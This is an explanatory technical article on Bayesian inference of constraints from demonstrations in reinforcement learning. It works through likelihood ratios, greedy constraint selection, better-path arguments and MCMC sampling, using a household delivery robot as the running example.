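# Inferring constraints from demonstrations with Bayesian methods, and asking about what the demonstrations leave open

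## Why might a demonstrator never go somewhere?

Constraint inference from demonstrations means working out which rules people follow by watching them do a task. It matters to designers of robots and driving software because the aim of a task ("get there quickly") is usually easy to write down, but the rules are not. Few people could list everything they avoid while carrying a tray through a house. So the designer records someone doing the job acceptably and has a computer program, the learner, guess the rules from the record. The record holds only what the person did, so a prohibition shows up, if at all, as a place nobody entered or an action nobody took. Such gaps can also have many other causes. Bayesian methods give each candidate rule a probability and revise it as demonstrations come in, and some then ask the person about the rules still in doubt.

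### A robot that watches ten deliveries

A household robot watches a person make ten deliveries from the kitchen to the study. Two equally good routes connect the rooms, and a rug covers the stretch of floor that only one of them uses. The house also has a far corner that is on no sensible route, and a room behind a locked door. During the ten deliveries, the person never goes onto the rug, into the far corner, or into the locked room.

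A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here is little more than where the person is standing. An *action* is something they can do there, such as a step to the left. A *reward* is a number given to each step for how well it serves the task. A reward of minus one per step, for instance, makes short routes score best. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and a *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions by someone doing the task acceptably. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task done in steps, consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

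A *constraint* is a rule that forbids certain states, actions or sequences of them. The usual way to add one is the constrained Markov decision process, which Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds a cost c of zero or more for each state and action, and a budget α for the total cost. The problem is then to find the policy that does the following:

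maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ α

Here E is an average over everything that might happen, r is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. With a budget of zero the constraint is *hard*, and the policy may never enter a state that carries a cost. With a budget above zero it is *soft*. If each step on the rug costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, then, ignoring the discount, the robot may take an average of one step on the rug in every ten deliveries. A soft constraint can therefore allow a serious violation if it is rare enough.

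To judge a gap, the learner also needs to predict what the person would have done without any rule. This prediction is the *nominal model*. A place's *nominal visit probability*, p0, is the chance under this model that a single delivery enters it. For the rug, p0 is 0.5, since only a rule or a taste would favour one route over the other. It is 0.01 for the far corner, because people occasionally wander, and 0 for the locked room.

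### Explanations for an absence

Someone who never enters a place may have any of these reasons, or several at once:

- The place is forbidden. The person would have crossed the rug, and a rule stopped them.
- They dislike it. No rule protects the rug, but it slips underfoot, and they would still cross it if the other way round were much longer.
- Going there does nothing for the task. This is the obvious reading of the far corner.
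- They cannot get there, as with the locked room.
- They do not know about it. A door behind a curtain might open on a shorter way to the study, and a visitor to the house would never use it.
- They missed it by chance. A person with two equal routes has to take one of them, and ten deliveries are not many.

Research on constraint inference has not always distinguished between what a demonstrator can't do and what it isn't allowed to do. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) defines constraints as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited" in the real system though the nominal model allows it. For example, a generic model of a car might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine, and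 the paper counts both limits as constraints. Treating them alike is harmless for predicting that car, but it causes problems when circumstances change. If a demonstrator never entered a room because it was locked, and someone later unlocks the door, a learner that recorded the room as "never enter" will stay out for no reason.

Whether a demonstrator avoids a state because it is banned or because they dislike it also affects what a learner does in new environments. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the shortest path earns 10 but passes through a state that may be banned. The next shortest path avoids that state and earns 9, and the expert always takes it. A ban on the state explains this, but so does a penalty of 1.5, which reduces the shortest path's reward to 8.5. In a new environment where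 the longer path earns only 8, a learner that inferred the ban still takes the longer path, while a learner that inferred the penalty takes the shortest one, because 8.5 is more than 8. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had already raised a related problem. They argued that a learner that treats a constraint as a penalty can't tell whether a person moved as they did to avoid the penalty or to do the task better. They therefore assumed that the learner knows the person's objective, and most later work makes the same assumption.

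That is a strong assumption, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to avoid it. Its method groups demonstrations by the demonstrators' apparent preferences, then learns a separate reward for each group and one set of constraints shared by all groups. If people who like rugs and people who hate them both walk around this rug, a rule becomes a better explanation than preference. The method would presumably still infer a rule from a preference that everyone shares.

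The demonstrator's ignorance gets less attention. In the model Scobee and Sastry use, the person chooses, with some randomness, among all the routes the map allows. In such a model, someone who has never noticed the curtained door looks the same as someone who has been told not to go through it.

### The usual loop

Anwar and colleagues named the task of recovering the constraints behind a set of demonstrations when the reward is known inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). (Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns a policy from rewards.) In their example, there is a lion on the lower and shorter of two bridges. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The learner's simulator contains no lion, so a learner that only maximizes reward would take the lower bridge and be eaten in the real world. But the learner can notice that the expert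 gave up reward by going the long way, and infer that something must be wrong with the short one.

Most ICRL methods turn this thought into a loop. On the deliveries it runs as follows:

1. Plan with no constraint at all. Half of the learner's planned deliveries cross the rug.
2. Compare the plans with the person's record. The plans enter the rug and the person never does.
3. Mark the rug as forbidden.
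4. Plan again under the new rule. Now every delivery takes the other route, as the person's did, and the loop stops.

In a harder layout, the second plan may include another shortcut that the expert never took. The learner then forbids that too, and keeps replanning and adding constraints until its plans look like the demonstrations.

Step 3 has to limit the constraints it adds, because forbidding everything the person did not visit would reproduce the record very well. Liu, Xu and colleagues call this the trivial solution. Scobee and Sastry avoid it by adding constraints one at a time. In each round they consider only constraints that no demonstration violates, and choose the one that rules out the largest share of the predicted behaviour, which is the unvisited place with the highest p0. They stop when the next constraint would improve the fit between predicted and recorded behaviour by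 less than a set threshold, and 0.1 worked well in their experiments.

If a share p0 of the predicted deliveries would enter a place, forbidding that place multiplies the probability of each remaining delivery by 1/(1 − p0). The gain in fit is the natural logarithm of that factor. The table is based on the assumption that the person always takes the route without the rug.

| Place | p0 | Gain in fit | Verdict after one delivery | Verdict after ten |
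|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 0.5 | 0.69 | forbidden | forbidden |
| Far corner | 0.01 | 0.01 | permitted | permitted |
| Locked room | 0 | 0 | permitted | permitted |

The last two columns are identical. Scobee and Sastry chose a measure of fit that does not depend on the number of demonstrations. This is sensible, because the probability of a whole record shrinks as the record grows, but it means the method marks the rug as forbidden just as firmly after one delivery as after ten, even though a person with no rule would avoid the rug on a single trip half of the time. The "permitted" label is no more reliable. The robot has no evidence that the corner is safe, but the corner gets the same label as the hallway the person walked down ten times.

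The experiments produced both missed constraints and false ones. In a simulated 9 by 9 grid, with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm missed a real prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left. Nobody heading for the goal would have made that move even if it were allowed, so its absence was no surprise. In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but left some of its cells unmarked, and it marked three empty cells with the same red cross as the correct ones. In the grid, false positives became rarer with more demonstrations, presumably because a larger set is more likely to include a visit to a permitted place, and one visit is enough to rule out a prohibition there. More demonstrations do not make the algorithm's conclusion any firmer for places that remain unvisited.

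Checking places one by one is impractical when positions and speeds vary continuously, so Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network that gives each state and action a score between 0 and 1. Training raises the score where the expert went and lowers it where the learner's current plan goes, with an extra term that favours forbidding as little as possible. The scores come from a single fitted network, and another network that fitted the demonstrations equally well could score the unvisited places quite differently, so a score of 0.7 should not be read as a 70% probability that a place is safe. Liu, Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three different forbidden regions that each explain the same demonstrations. A preference for small constraints will select one of the three, but that preference comes from the designer and nothing in the expert's behaviour supports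 it.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) calls the output of such methods a "point estimate", meaning a single constraint that may be wrong, with no account of the alternatives. Yet the same paper says that if no expert visited some places, it is reasonable to conclude that they are unsafe, which is the inference that causes the problem. The inference is reasonable for the paper's simulated robots, because the rewards pull them towards the forbidden side, so staying away is evidence of a constraint. In a house, a person has no particular wish to visit most of the places they skip, so staying away is weaker evidence.

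### Where the Bayesian approach came from

The Bayesian approach predates ICRL and was first applied to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring someone's reward from their behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir pointed out that behaviour usually contains too little information to identify a single reward. In their small example, an expert keeps choosing an action that may lead to any of three states, and a high reward at any one of them would explain the choice. They therefore computed a probability distribution over rewards, using a model of an expert who picks better actions more often but can make mistakes.

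Work on learning constraints picked up around 2018, when Chou and colleagues reasoned that if a demonstrator passed up a more efficient path, that path must break some unknown constraint. Scobee and Sastry followed a year later with a likelihood method. Bayesian treatments of constraints began at about the same time. In *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for a 2019 conference, Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2020) inferred goals together with constraints that may apply during only part of a demonstration. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) computed a full distribution over the possible constraints and noted that a learner could use it to decide what to ask. Liu, Luo and colleagues proposed an approximate version for larger problems in the same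 year.

Some recent methods still infer a single constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) picks the one that best separates the states the learner visits from those the expert visits. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) train one neural constraint on the expert's safe paths and on higher-reward paths that a learned model of the robot's motion generates near them. This improves on earlier ICRL because the robot doesn't have to do any dangerous exploration.

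## When is an absence evidence of a prohibition?

An unvisited place is evidence of a prohibition only to the extent that the demonstrator would have gone there if it were allowed. Under one common model of the demonstrator, a short calculation gives the exact strength of that evidence.

### The likelihood ratio

Scobee and Sastry assume a *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator, meaning someone who picks better options exponentially more often than worse ones. Let ξ be a path from start to goal, R(ξ) its total reward, and β a number for how reliably the person picks good paths. If nothing is forbidden, the probability of a path is

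P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(βR) over every path the map allows, so that the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 all paths are equally likely. At β = 1, with a reward of minus one per step, a path is about 2.7 times as likely as one that is a step longer. The formula assumes that the learner knows the reward and that the dynamics are deterministic, so each action always has the same result.

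Now suppose a rule forbids some region, and the person chooses in the same way among the paths that remain. The paths through the region drop out of the sum. They held a share p0 of the total probability, so Z shrinks to (1 − p0)Z, and the probability of every remaining path becomes

P(ξ given the rule) = P(ξ) / (1 − p0)

If the person makes n independent demonstrations and all of them avoid the region, this factor comes in n times:

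P(record if forbidden) / P(record if permitted) = (1 − p0)^(−n)

This is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the record is with the rule than without it. It doesn't depend on which permitted paths the person took, because the rule multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. A single demonstration that enters the region makes the ratio zero.

To get a probability, the learner also needs a *prior*, the probability it gives the rule before seeing any demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the demonstrations are the odds before them times the likelihood ratio. A prior of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. After ten deliveries the ratio for the rug is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the odds become 1,024 to 9, or a probability of about 0.99. For each region, the table compares a house where only that region is forbidden with a house that has no rules.

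| Place | p0 | Probability of a rule after one delivery | Ratio after ten | Probability after ten | Deliveries needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1,024 | 0.99 | 8 |
| Far corner | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 512 |
| Locked room | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | no number is enough |

After one delivery, the probability that the rug is forbidden is 0.18, but Scobee and Sastry's method already marks it as forbidden. The locked room stays at 0.10, the designer's prior, however many deliveries the person makes. The corner's probability also comes almost entirely from the prior. If the designer had started from 0.5, the corner would be at 0.53 after ten deliveries.

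When p0 is small, the ratio is close to e raised to the power n × p0, where n × p0 is the number of deliveries that the learner expected to enter the region. Raising the probability of a prohibition from 0.1 to 0.95 takes about five expected visits that never happen. In ten deliveries, the learner expected 0.1 visits to the corner.

### How people read a gap

People seem to weigh absences in a similar way. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng and colleagues, 2017) considers two readings of an event that has not occurred. Either it is possible and hasn't happened yet, or it never happens. A Bayesian analysis predicts that the less expected the absence was, the more it supports the second reading. Two experiments varied how much people should expect an absence and asked them to judge patterns in the data. Their answers were consistent with a simple Bayesian model. These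 results concern how people interpret absences and don't establish that any particular absence reflects a rule, but they do suggest that someone teaching a robot might reasonably expect it to notice a conspicuous detour.

Psychologists who study how people generalize from examples use a closely related idea, the *size principle*. Suppose a person stands on ten tiles chosen at random from the permitted floor, and all ten are bare wood. One hypothesis is that all 40 tiles are permitted, and another is that only the 20 bare ones are. Each tile had a 1 in 40 chance of being chosen under the first hypothesis and a 1 in 20 chance under the second, so the ten tiles favour the smaller region by a factor of 2¹⁰. This is the likelihood ratio above with p0 = 0.5, since half of the larger region lies on the rug.

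The size principle holds only if the examples are drawn from the permitted region. If a researcher had chosen the ten tiles in advance and then asked whether each was permitted, both hypotheses would predict the same ten answers and the ratio would be 1. Likewise, if someone had told the person demonstrating which route to walk, or had thrown away the recordings in which the rug was visible, the rug would be absent from the record whether or not walking on it was prohibited, so its absence would carry no information.

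### Different errands and random outcomes

The ten deliveries all had the same start and goal. When demonstrations have different ones, each has its own p0 and the learner multiplies the separate ratios:

1/(1 − p0₁) × 1/(1 − p0₂) × … × 1/(1 − p0ₙ)

Suppose five deliveries start in the kitchen, where p0 for the rug is 0.5, and five start right beside the study, where it is 0.02. The first five multiply the odds of a prohibition by 32, and the other five by only 1.11. The probability that the rug is prohibited ends at 0.80, instead of the 0.99 it would reach if all ten started in the kitchen. Averaging the ten values of p0 first would give 0.69, which is too low because it understates the evidence from the informative errands. A single errand with p0 = 0.99 would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.92, so choosing the errands can help.

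The simple rescaling fails when the dynamics are random. If a step near the rug sometimes ends in a slip onto it, a person who knows of a rule will keep further away, so the rule changes the relative probabilities of the permitted paths. The learner has to work out how the person would act under each hypothesis, then compare the probabilities these give to each recorded action. Scobee and Sastry argue that their formula still holds approximately if chance has little effect on the person's choices, and leave the full treatment to later work.

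Scobee and Sastry suggest a correction that assumes whoever supplied the demonstrations kept only those that obeyed the rules. If a step has a 20% chance of ending on the rug, a fifth of those steps will be missing from the record, and the learner divides the probabilities of the other outcomes by 0.8. They stress that the adjusted probabilities describe the selected record, not what happens when a robot takes that step on the real floor. A robot that planned with them would wrongly treat the step as safe.

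### Adding the most surprising gap first

Scobee and Sastry give every candidate constraint the same prior, so the most probable one has the highest likelihood ratio. Because that ratio, (1 − p0)^(−n), rises with p0 for any n, their greedy algorithm makes the best single addition each round by choosing the unvisited region with the highest p0. It then recalculates p0 for the remaining candidates, since the new constraint changes the predicted paths.

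The standard algorithm for this model counts every visit to a region, so a delivery with five steps on the rug counts five times. To calculate p0, Scobee and Sastry changed the algorithm to count each path only once, when it first enters the region.

Choosing the best set of several constraints means covering as much of the predicted behaviour as possible with a fixed number of regions, which is known to be a hard problem. After i rounds, the greedy shortcut is guaranteed to have chosen constraints that rule out at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would rule out. That is 75% after two rounds and never less than about 63%.

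The guarantee is about coverage, not whether the inferred constraints are correct. Forbidding an unvisited region never makes the record less probable, and makes it more probable whenever p0 is above zero. Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would therefore eventually forbid every reachable spot the person didn't visit. Scobee and Sastry saw the beginnings of this in their simulated grid. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the record closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

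With their usual threshold of 0.1 on the gain in fit, they add a constraint when p0 is above about 0.095. For a region at that threshold, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 after one demonstration, 2.7 after ten and about 22,000 after a hundred. With a prior of 0.1, the probability that the region is prohibited is then 0.11, 0.23 and more than 0.999, respectively.

A prior can do the job of a stopping rule, but its threshold for p0 falls as demonstrations accumulate, whereas Scobee and Sastry's threshold stays fixed. At prior odds of 1 to 9, a rule becomes more likely than not once its likelihood ratio exceeds 9, which requires a p0 of about 0.20 with ten demonstrations and 0.02 with a hundred.

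Both versions need every demonstration to be free of violations, and Scobee and Sastry name occasional violations as a problem for future work.

### A better path not taken

As β grows, the demonstrator comes closer to a perfect planner. If every best path crosses a region, p0 approaches 1, and one demonstration that avoids the region is enough to make the ratio as large as one likes. In the limit the inference becomes a matter of logic: any better path that the person passed up must break a constraint. (The rug gains nothing from this, since the two routes are equally good and p0 is 0.5 at every β.)

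Chou and colleagues built their 2018 method on this limiting case. Their program takes a demonstration and samples physically possible, lower-cost paths with the same start and goal. All of these paths must be unsafe. The program then looks for a set of forbidden grid cells that includes at least one cell on every lower-cost path and no cell the demonstrator entered.

Knowing that at least one cell on a path is forbidden narrows the possibilities only slightly if the path is long. Suppose a path that does better than the demonstration on the task objective has three intermediate cells. Knowing that this path is unsafe rules out only one of the eight combinations of permitted and forbidden cells, the one in which all three are permitted. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample paths that differ from the demonstration at a single point. If such a path does better on the objective, the changed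 point must be forbidden.

A test of this reasoning used a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256 if the program used only the fact that visited cells are safe, and to 3 if it also used the better paths that the demonstrator didn't take. It couldn't reduce them further because none of those better paths went through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

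The argument also reveals little about the inside of a forbidden area. Chou and colleagues prove that if each step covers at most a distance Δx, their method can show for certain that a state is forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the area's edge. If cost is the length of the path, a straight stretch of a demonstration reveals no forbidden states, because no other path between its endpoints is shorter.

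People don't plan perfectly, so Chou and colleagues also let a demonstration cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the best permitted path. Only paths that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ are then certain to be unsafe, and there may be few of them if δ is large. For human driving in a simulator, they gave each path a probability of being unsafe, which was 1 for paths costing less than 90% of the human's and fell steadily to 0 as the cost approached the human's own. The error was higher than in any of their other experiments. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) still assumes a known reward and demonstrations within a set factor of the optimum.

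Other work drops the assumption of global optimality. A path is *locally optimal* if no small permitted change would improve it, even though a completely different path might be better. Someone who always walks round the left side of a table may take an efficient path on that side and never have noticed that the right side is shorter. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) requires only approximate local optimality, and recovers the constraint together with unknown parameters of the cost. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) also assumes only local optimality. This weaker assumption supports fewer inferences. If a slight change would have improved the path, something must be blocking that change, but the right side of the table could still be open.

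### Counterfactual KKT

Zhang and colleagues revived the argument about better paths with a method called Counterfactual KKT. A locally optimal solution to a constrained problem satisfies equations called the KKT conditions. A counterfactual here is an imagined continuation that the expert did not follow.

Their Lemma 1 is a careful version of the 2018 argument. It considers replacing H consecutive actions on a globally optimal expert path with different ones, then continuing from wherever they lead in the best way the constraints allow. If the total reward is higher than the expert's, at least one of the H replacement steps must break a constraint. Otherwise, those steps and the continuation would form a permitted path better than the expert's, contradicting the expert's optimality. The comparison must include the continuation because a burst of speed may earn more reward for a second and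 then lead to a dead end.

In practice the method does the following:

1. Fit a model of the robot's motion to the expert's recordings, and a second model that estimates future reward from each state.
2. Take stretches of 24 steps from the recordings and generate 64 randomly altered versions of each.
3. Keep the versions whose estimated total reward is higher than that of the expert's actions.
4. Train a neural network to give these a high constraint score on average and to give the expert's own steps a low one, with extra terms based on the KKT conditions.

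Zhang and colleagues compared Counterfactual KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns constraints from the expert's recordings plus others that may contain violations. On five simulated robots, Counterfactual KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97%. Violating steps per 1,000 fell from 87.5 to 2.8 for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, and from 170 to 74 for a two-legged one. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 would be perfect. The constraint learner used only safe recordings, but the final policies for the five robots also trained on the recordings that may contain violations, so these results don't show that the whole process works without unsafe data.

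The lemma requires a globally optimal expert, an exact model of the motion and exact future values, and the method isn't guaranteed any of these. Zhang and colleagues describe the demonstrations as locally optimal. The alterations are also large. The robots' commands lie between −1 and 1, and the random changes have a standard deviation of 2 before the program limits the altered commands to that range, so most end up at −1 or 1. Local optimality gives no guarantee about changes of that size, so if an expert had overlooked a better path, the method could mark that path as forbidden.

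The paper uses the lemma as a guide and checks it against the true constraints. Between 92% and 100% of the selected continuations contained a real violation. This is good support for the selection rule on these robots, but the tasks favour it. In two of the five tasks, the constraint is a speed limit and the reward increases with speed, so nearly any behaviour with a higher reward will break the limit. A household task with a fixed destination doesn't reward violations in this way.

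The lemma also doesn't fully justify step 4. It guarantees only one bad step somewhere in a continuation, but the training raises the average score of all 24 steps. On a hopping robot with a restricted foot joint, about a quarter of the states in the selected continuations were permitted.

When Zhang and colleagues trained on the counterfactuals alone, the network ranked states fairly well but rejected every transition in the test data. Training on the KKT terms alone usually permitted too much. The inference that better paths must be unsafe helps to rank states by how likely they are to be unsafe, but on these robots, setting the threshold between safe and unsafe required the expert's own steps.

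### A wrong reward or a wrong β

Everything above depends on p0, a prediction that can be wrong. Suppose the route without the rug has better light, the person prefers it for that reason, and the learner's reward function omits light. Even with no rule, the person would cross the rug on only 5% of deliveries. After ten deliveries, the correct ratio is 1.7 and the probability of a rule should be 0.16. The learner still uses p0 = 0.5 and calculates a probability of 0.99. Further deliveries make the error worse, since each one doubles a ratio that should rise by only about 5%.

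A wrong β can make the learner too confident in a rule or not confident enough. Suppose the rug route is one step shorter than the only other route. Each delivery by the longer route then multiplies the odds of a rule by 1 + e^β. A learner that assumes the person plans reliably, with β = 3, will be 99.9% sure of a rule after three such deliveries. If the person actually pays little attention to distance, with β = 0.1, the learner should be only 51% sure.

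If a learner assumes too low a β, it can infer a rule against entering places that people simply have no reason to visit. Suppose a detour through the far corner adds ten steps and serves no purpose. If the only options are the direct route and the detour, β = 0.46 gives the p0 of 0.01 used so far. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 instead predicts a visit to the corner on 27% of deliveries, so ten deliveries without a visit raise its probability of a rule to 0.72.

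Scobee and Sastry leave β out of their equations and assume that the reward already has the right scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the reward has to get the sizes of the differences between paths right as well as their ranking.

When Zhang and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the reward, violations rose on all five robots. On a four-legged robot with restricted joints, for example, they rose from 15 to 89 steps per 1,000. A second network, also trained to match how the true reward changes from point to point, did better on every robot. But that training requires the true reward, which a learner that has to estimate the reward doesn't have.

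Scobee and Sastry used a more practical safeguard in their experiment with volunteers walking around an obstacle. They first recorded people crossing the same space without the obstacle and fitted the reward to those walks, so the nominal model already included the habits of walkers in that room. In the house, this would mean recording deliveries before anyone laid the rug. The safeguard works as long as the rug is the only thing that has changed.

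## How is a probability computed for each candidate constraint?

The likelihood ratio compares a house that has one particular rule with a house that has none. A real house could have any combination of rules, so the learner has to assign a probability to every combination.

### Too many combinations to list

If any of k states might be forbidden, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of forbidden states. A 25-cell floor has about 34 million sets, which a program would take about nine hours to process at a millisecond each. A 100-cell floor has about 10³⁰ sets, which would take about 40 trillion years even at a billion sets per second.

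The evidence about one rule depends on which other rules exist, so judging each state separately would avoid the problem but ignore this dependence. Suppose a house has three equally good routes to the study. One crosses the rug, one crosses a waxed patch of floor, and one crosses neither. The person makes four deliveries, all by the route that crosses neither. The two possible rules, one against crossing the rug and one against crossing the waxed patch, have independent priors of 0.1 each.

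| What is forbidden | Prior | Probability of the four deliveries | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | (1/3)⁴ = 0.012 | 0.32 |
| Rug only | 0.09 | (1/2)⁴ = 0.063 | 0.18 |
| Wax only | 0.09 | (1/2)⁴ = 0.063 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.01 | 1 | 0.32 |

Each posterior is the prior times the probability of the deliveries, divided by the total of these products so that the column adds up to 1. The probability that the rug is forbidden is the sum of the two rows where it is, or 0.50. If someone then tells the learner that the wax is forbidden, this probability rises to 0.64, and if they say the wax is permitted, it falls to 0.36. When the wax is forbidden, a person free to use the rug would cross it on half of their deliveries instead of a third, so the lack of crossings is stronger evidence that the rug is forbidden too.

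For 100 cells, this table would need about 10³⁰ rows. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the posterior over constraints has no closed form, meaning that no formula gives it directly. The learner has to approximate it, for example by sampling rule sets so that more probable sets appear more often.

### What a sampler does

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) is a family of methods for drawing samples from the posterior. The program moves between hypotheses in small steps, with a rule for accepting steps that makes it spend time at each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. The rule uses only the ratio of two hypotheses' posterior probabilities, so the program never has to sum over all the hypotheses.

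Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had long used MCMC to infer rewards. Papadimitriou and colleagues' method, Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), infers constraints and, like most ICRL methods, takes the reward as given.

A hypothesis can be written in two parts, as in a later method described by Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*. Each candidate constraint has an on/off marker, which records whether it is a constraint at all, and a penalty that reduces the reward whenever someone violates it. A sampler for constraints then goes through these steps:

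1. Start from a random set of markers and penalties.
2. Propose a small change: switch one marker on or off, or add a small random amount to one penalty.
3. Plan the task again under the proposed rules, and work out how probable each recorded action would be.
4. Multiply these probabilities together and then by the prior. If the result is higher than for the current hypothesis, move to the proposal. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
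5. Write down the current hypothesis, whether or not it has changed, and go back to step 2.

In the house with three routes, suppose the program is at "nothing forbidden" and proposes to forbid the rug. The ratio is 0.18 to 0.32, so the program moves with probability 0.56. If it moves and then proposes to forbid the wax as well, the ratio is above 1, so it always makes that move. After many thousands of steps, it has spent about 32% of its time at "nothing", 18% at each single rule and 32% at "both". These shares match the table, which the program did not need to compute.

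### The probability of an action

Step 3 needs a model of how people choose. The usual one in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out, applies the Boltzmann-rational idea to single actions instead of whole paths:

P(a given s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect if they take action a in state s and act as well as possible afterwards. The sum runs over every action b available in that state. Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded actions gives the likelihood of the record.

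Suppose a person in the hallway can turn left, over the rug, and reach the study in four steps, or turn right and reach it in six. With β = 1 and no rule against stepping on the rug, they turn right with probability 0.12. If the rule exists and breaking it carries a penalty of 10, the left turn is worth −14 instead of −4, and they turn right with probability 0.9997. Seeing a single right turn therefore multiplies the odds of the rule by 8.4, which raises its probability from a prior of 0.1 to 0.48.

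Because the penalty is finite, a mistake doesn't reduce the rule's probability to zero, as it would in Scobee and Sastry's version. One left turn would reduce the odds by a factor of about 2,600, and four right turns would more than make up for that. The drawback is that the size of the penalty is hard to infer from the record. Penalties of 10 and 100 would predict almost exactly the same behaviour, since the person turns right practically every time under either. The difference would matter in a new house where the way round is 30 steps longer.

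The simple rescaling by 1/(1 − p0) fails when outcomes are random, but this model still works because Q averages over everything that might happen next. If a step beside the rug has a 20% chance of ending on it, a penalty of 10 lowers that step's value by 2.

Using single actions also lets the learner work from an incomplete path. Each recorded action contributes its own factor, so the learner can leave out the stretches that a camera missed. Papadimitriou and colleagues list this as a main advantage of BICRL, which can learn from partial trajectories and even from disconnected state-action pairs. How informative a fragment is depends on which part of the path it covers. A recording of the turn in the hallway contributes the whole factor of 8.4, while one that starts after the turn, in a corridor with only one sensible way to walk, contributes a factor close to 1 and reveals almost nothing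 about the rug.

### From samples to a probability for each state

The program estimates the probability that a state is forbidden as the fraction of recorded hypotheses that forbid it. With 1,000 independent samples, an estimate near 0.5 will usually be within three percentage points of the true posterior. But successive samples differ by at most one change, so the program needs many more than 1,000 to reach this accuracy.

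These figures don't show how the constraints on different states depend on each other. Suppose there are two equally good routes, one of which crosses two adjacent cells of rug, and the person takes the other route ten times. A ban on either cell would close the rug route, so the demonstrations can't show which cell is banned. With a prior of 0.1 for each cell, the posterior is 0.47 for a ban on the first cell only, 0.47 for the second only, 0.05 for both and 0.004 for neither. Each cell therefore has a probability of 0.52 of being forbidden. A robot that treated the two cells as independent would put the chance that it may cross the rug at 23%, when the correct figure is 0.4%. The dependence can be recovered from the full set of samples, but not from a map of per-state probabilities.

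A sampler can go wrong in the same example. To get from "first cell only" to "second cell only" by changing one marker at a time, the program has to pass through "both" or "neither", and both are improbable. It accepts a proposal to add the second cell about one time in nine with a prior of 0.1, and about one time in a hundred with a prior of 0.01, which might be more reasonable on a large floor. A short run could therefore stay at "first cell only" throughout and report a probability of 1 for that cell and 0 for the other. The usual check is to run the program from several starting points and compare the results.

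### The cost of planning at every step

Every proposal changes the rules, which can alter the value of actions far from where the change applies. If the rug becomes forbidden, turning left in the hallway gets worse, and leaving the kitchen by the hallway door may too. The program therefore has to solve the planning problem again before it accepts or rejects each proposal.

Replanning takes a fraction of a second on a floor of 100 cells. For a walking robot, finding a good policy can take a long period of trial and error in simulation. If each replanning took ten minutes, 10,000 proposals would take 69 days. Liu and colleagues classify BICRL in their survey as a method for discrete states, and the time needed for replanning is one reason it would be hard to use for anything much larger.

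Planning also requires knowing what each action leads to. According to *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), BICRL assumes a model that can give the outcome of any action in any state, which designers often don't have. Q-learning estimates Q from experience and generally doesn't need such a model. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) applies Q-learning to demonstrations by experts who follow unknown constraints, to learn a safe policy.

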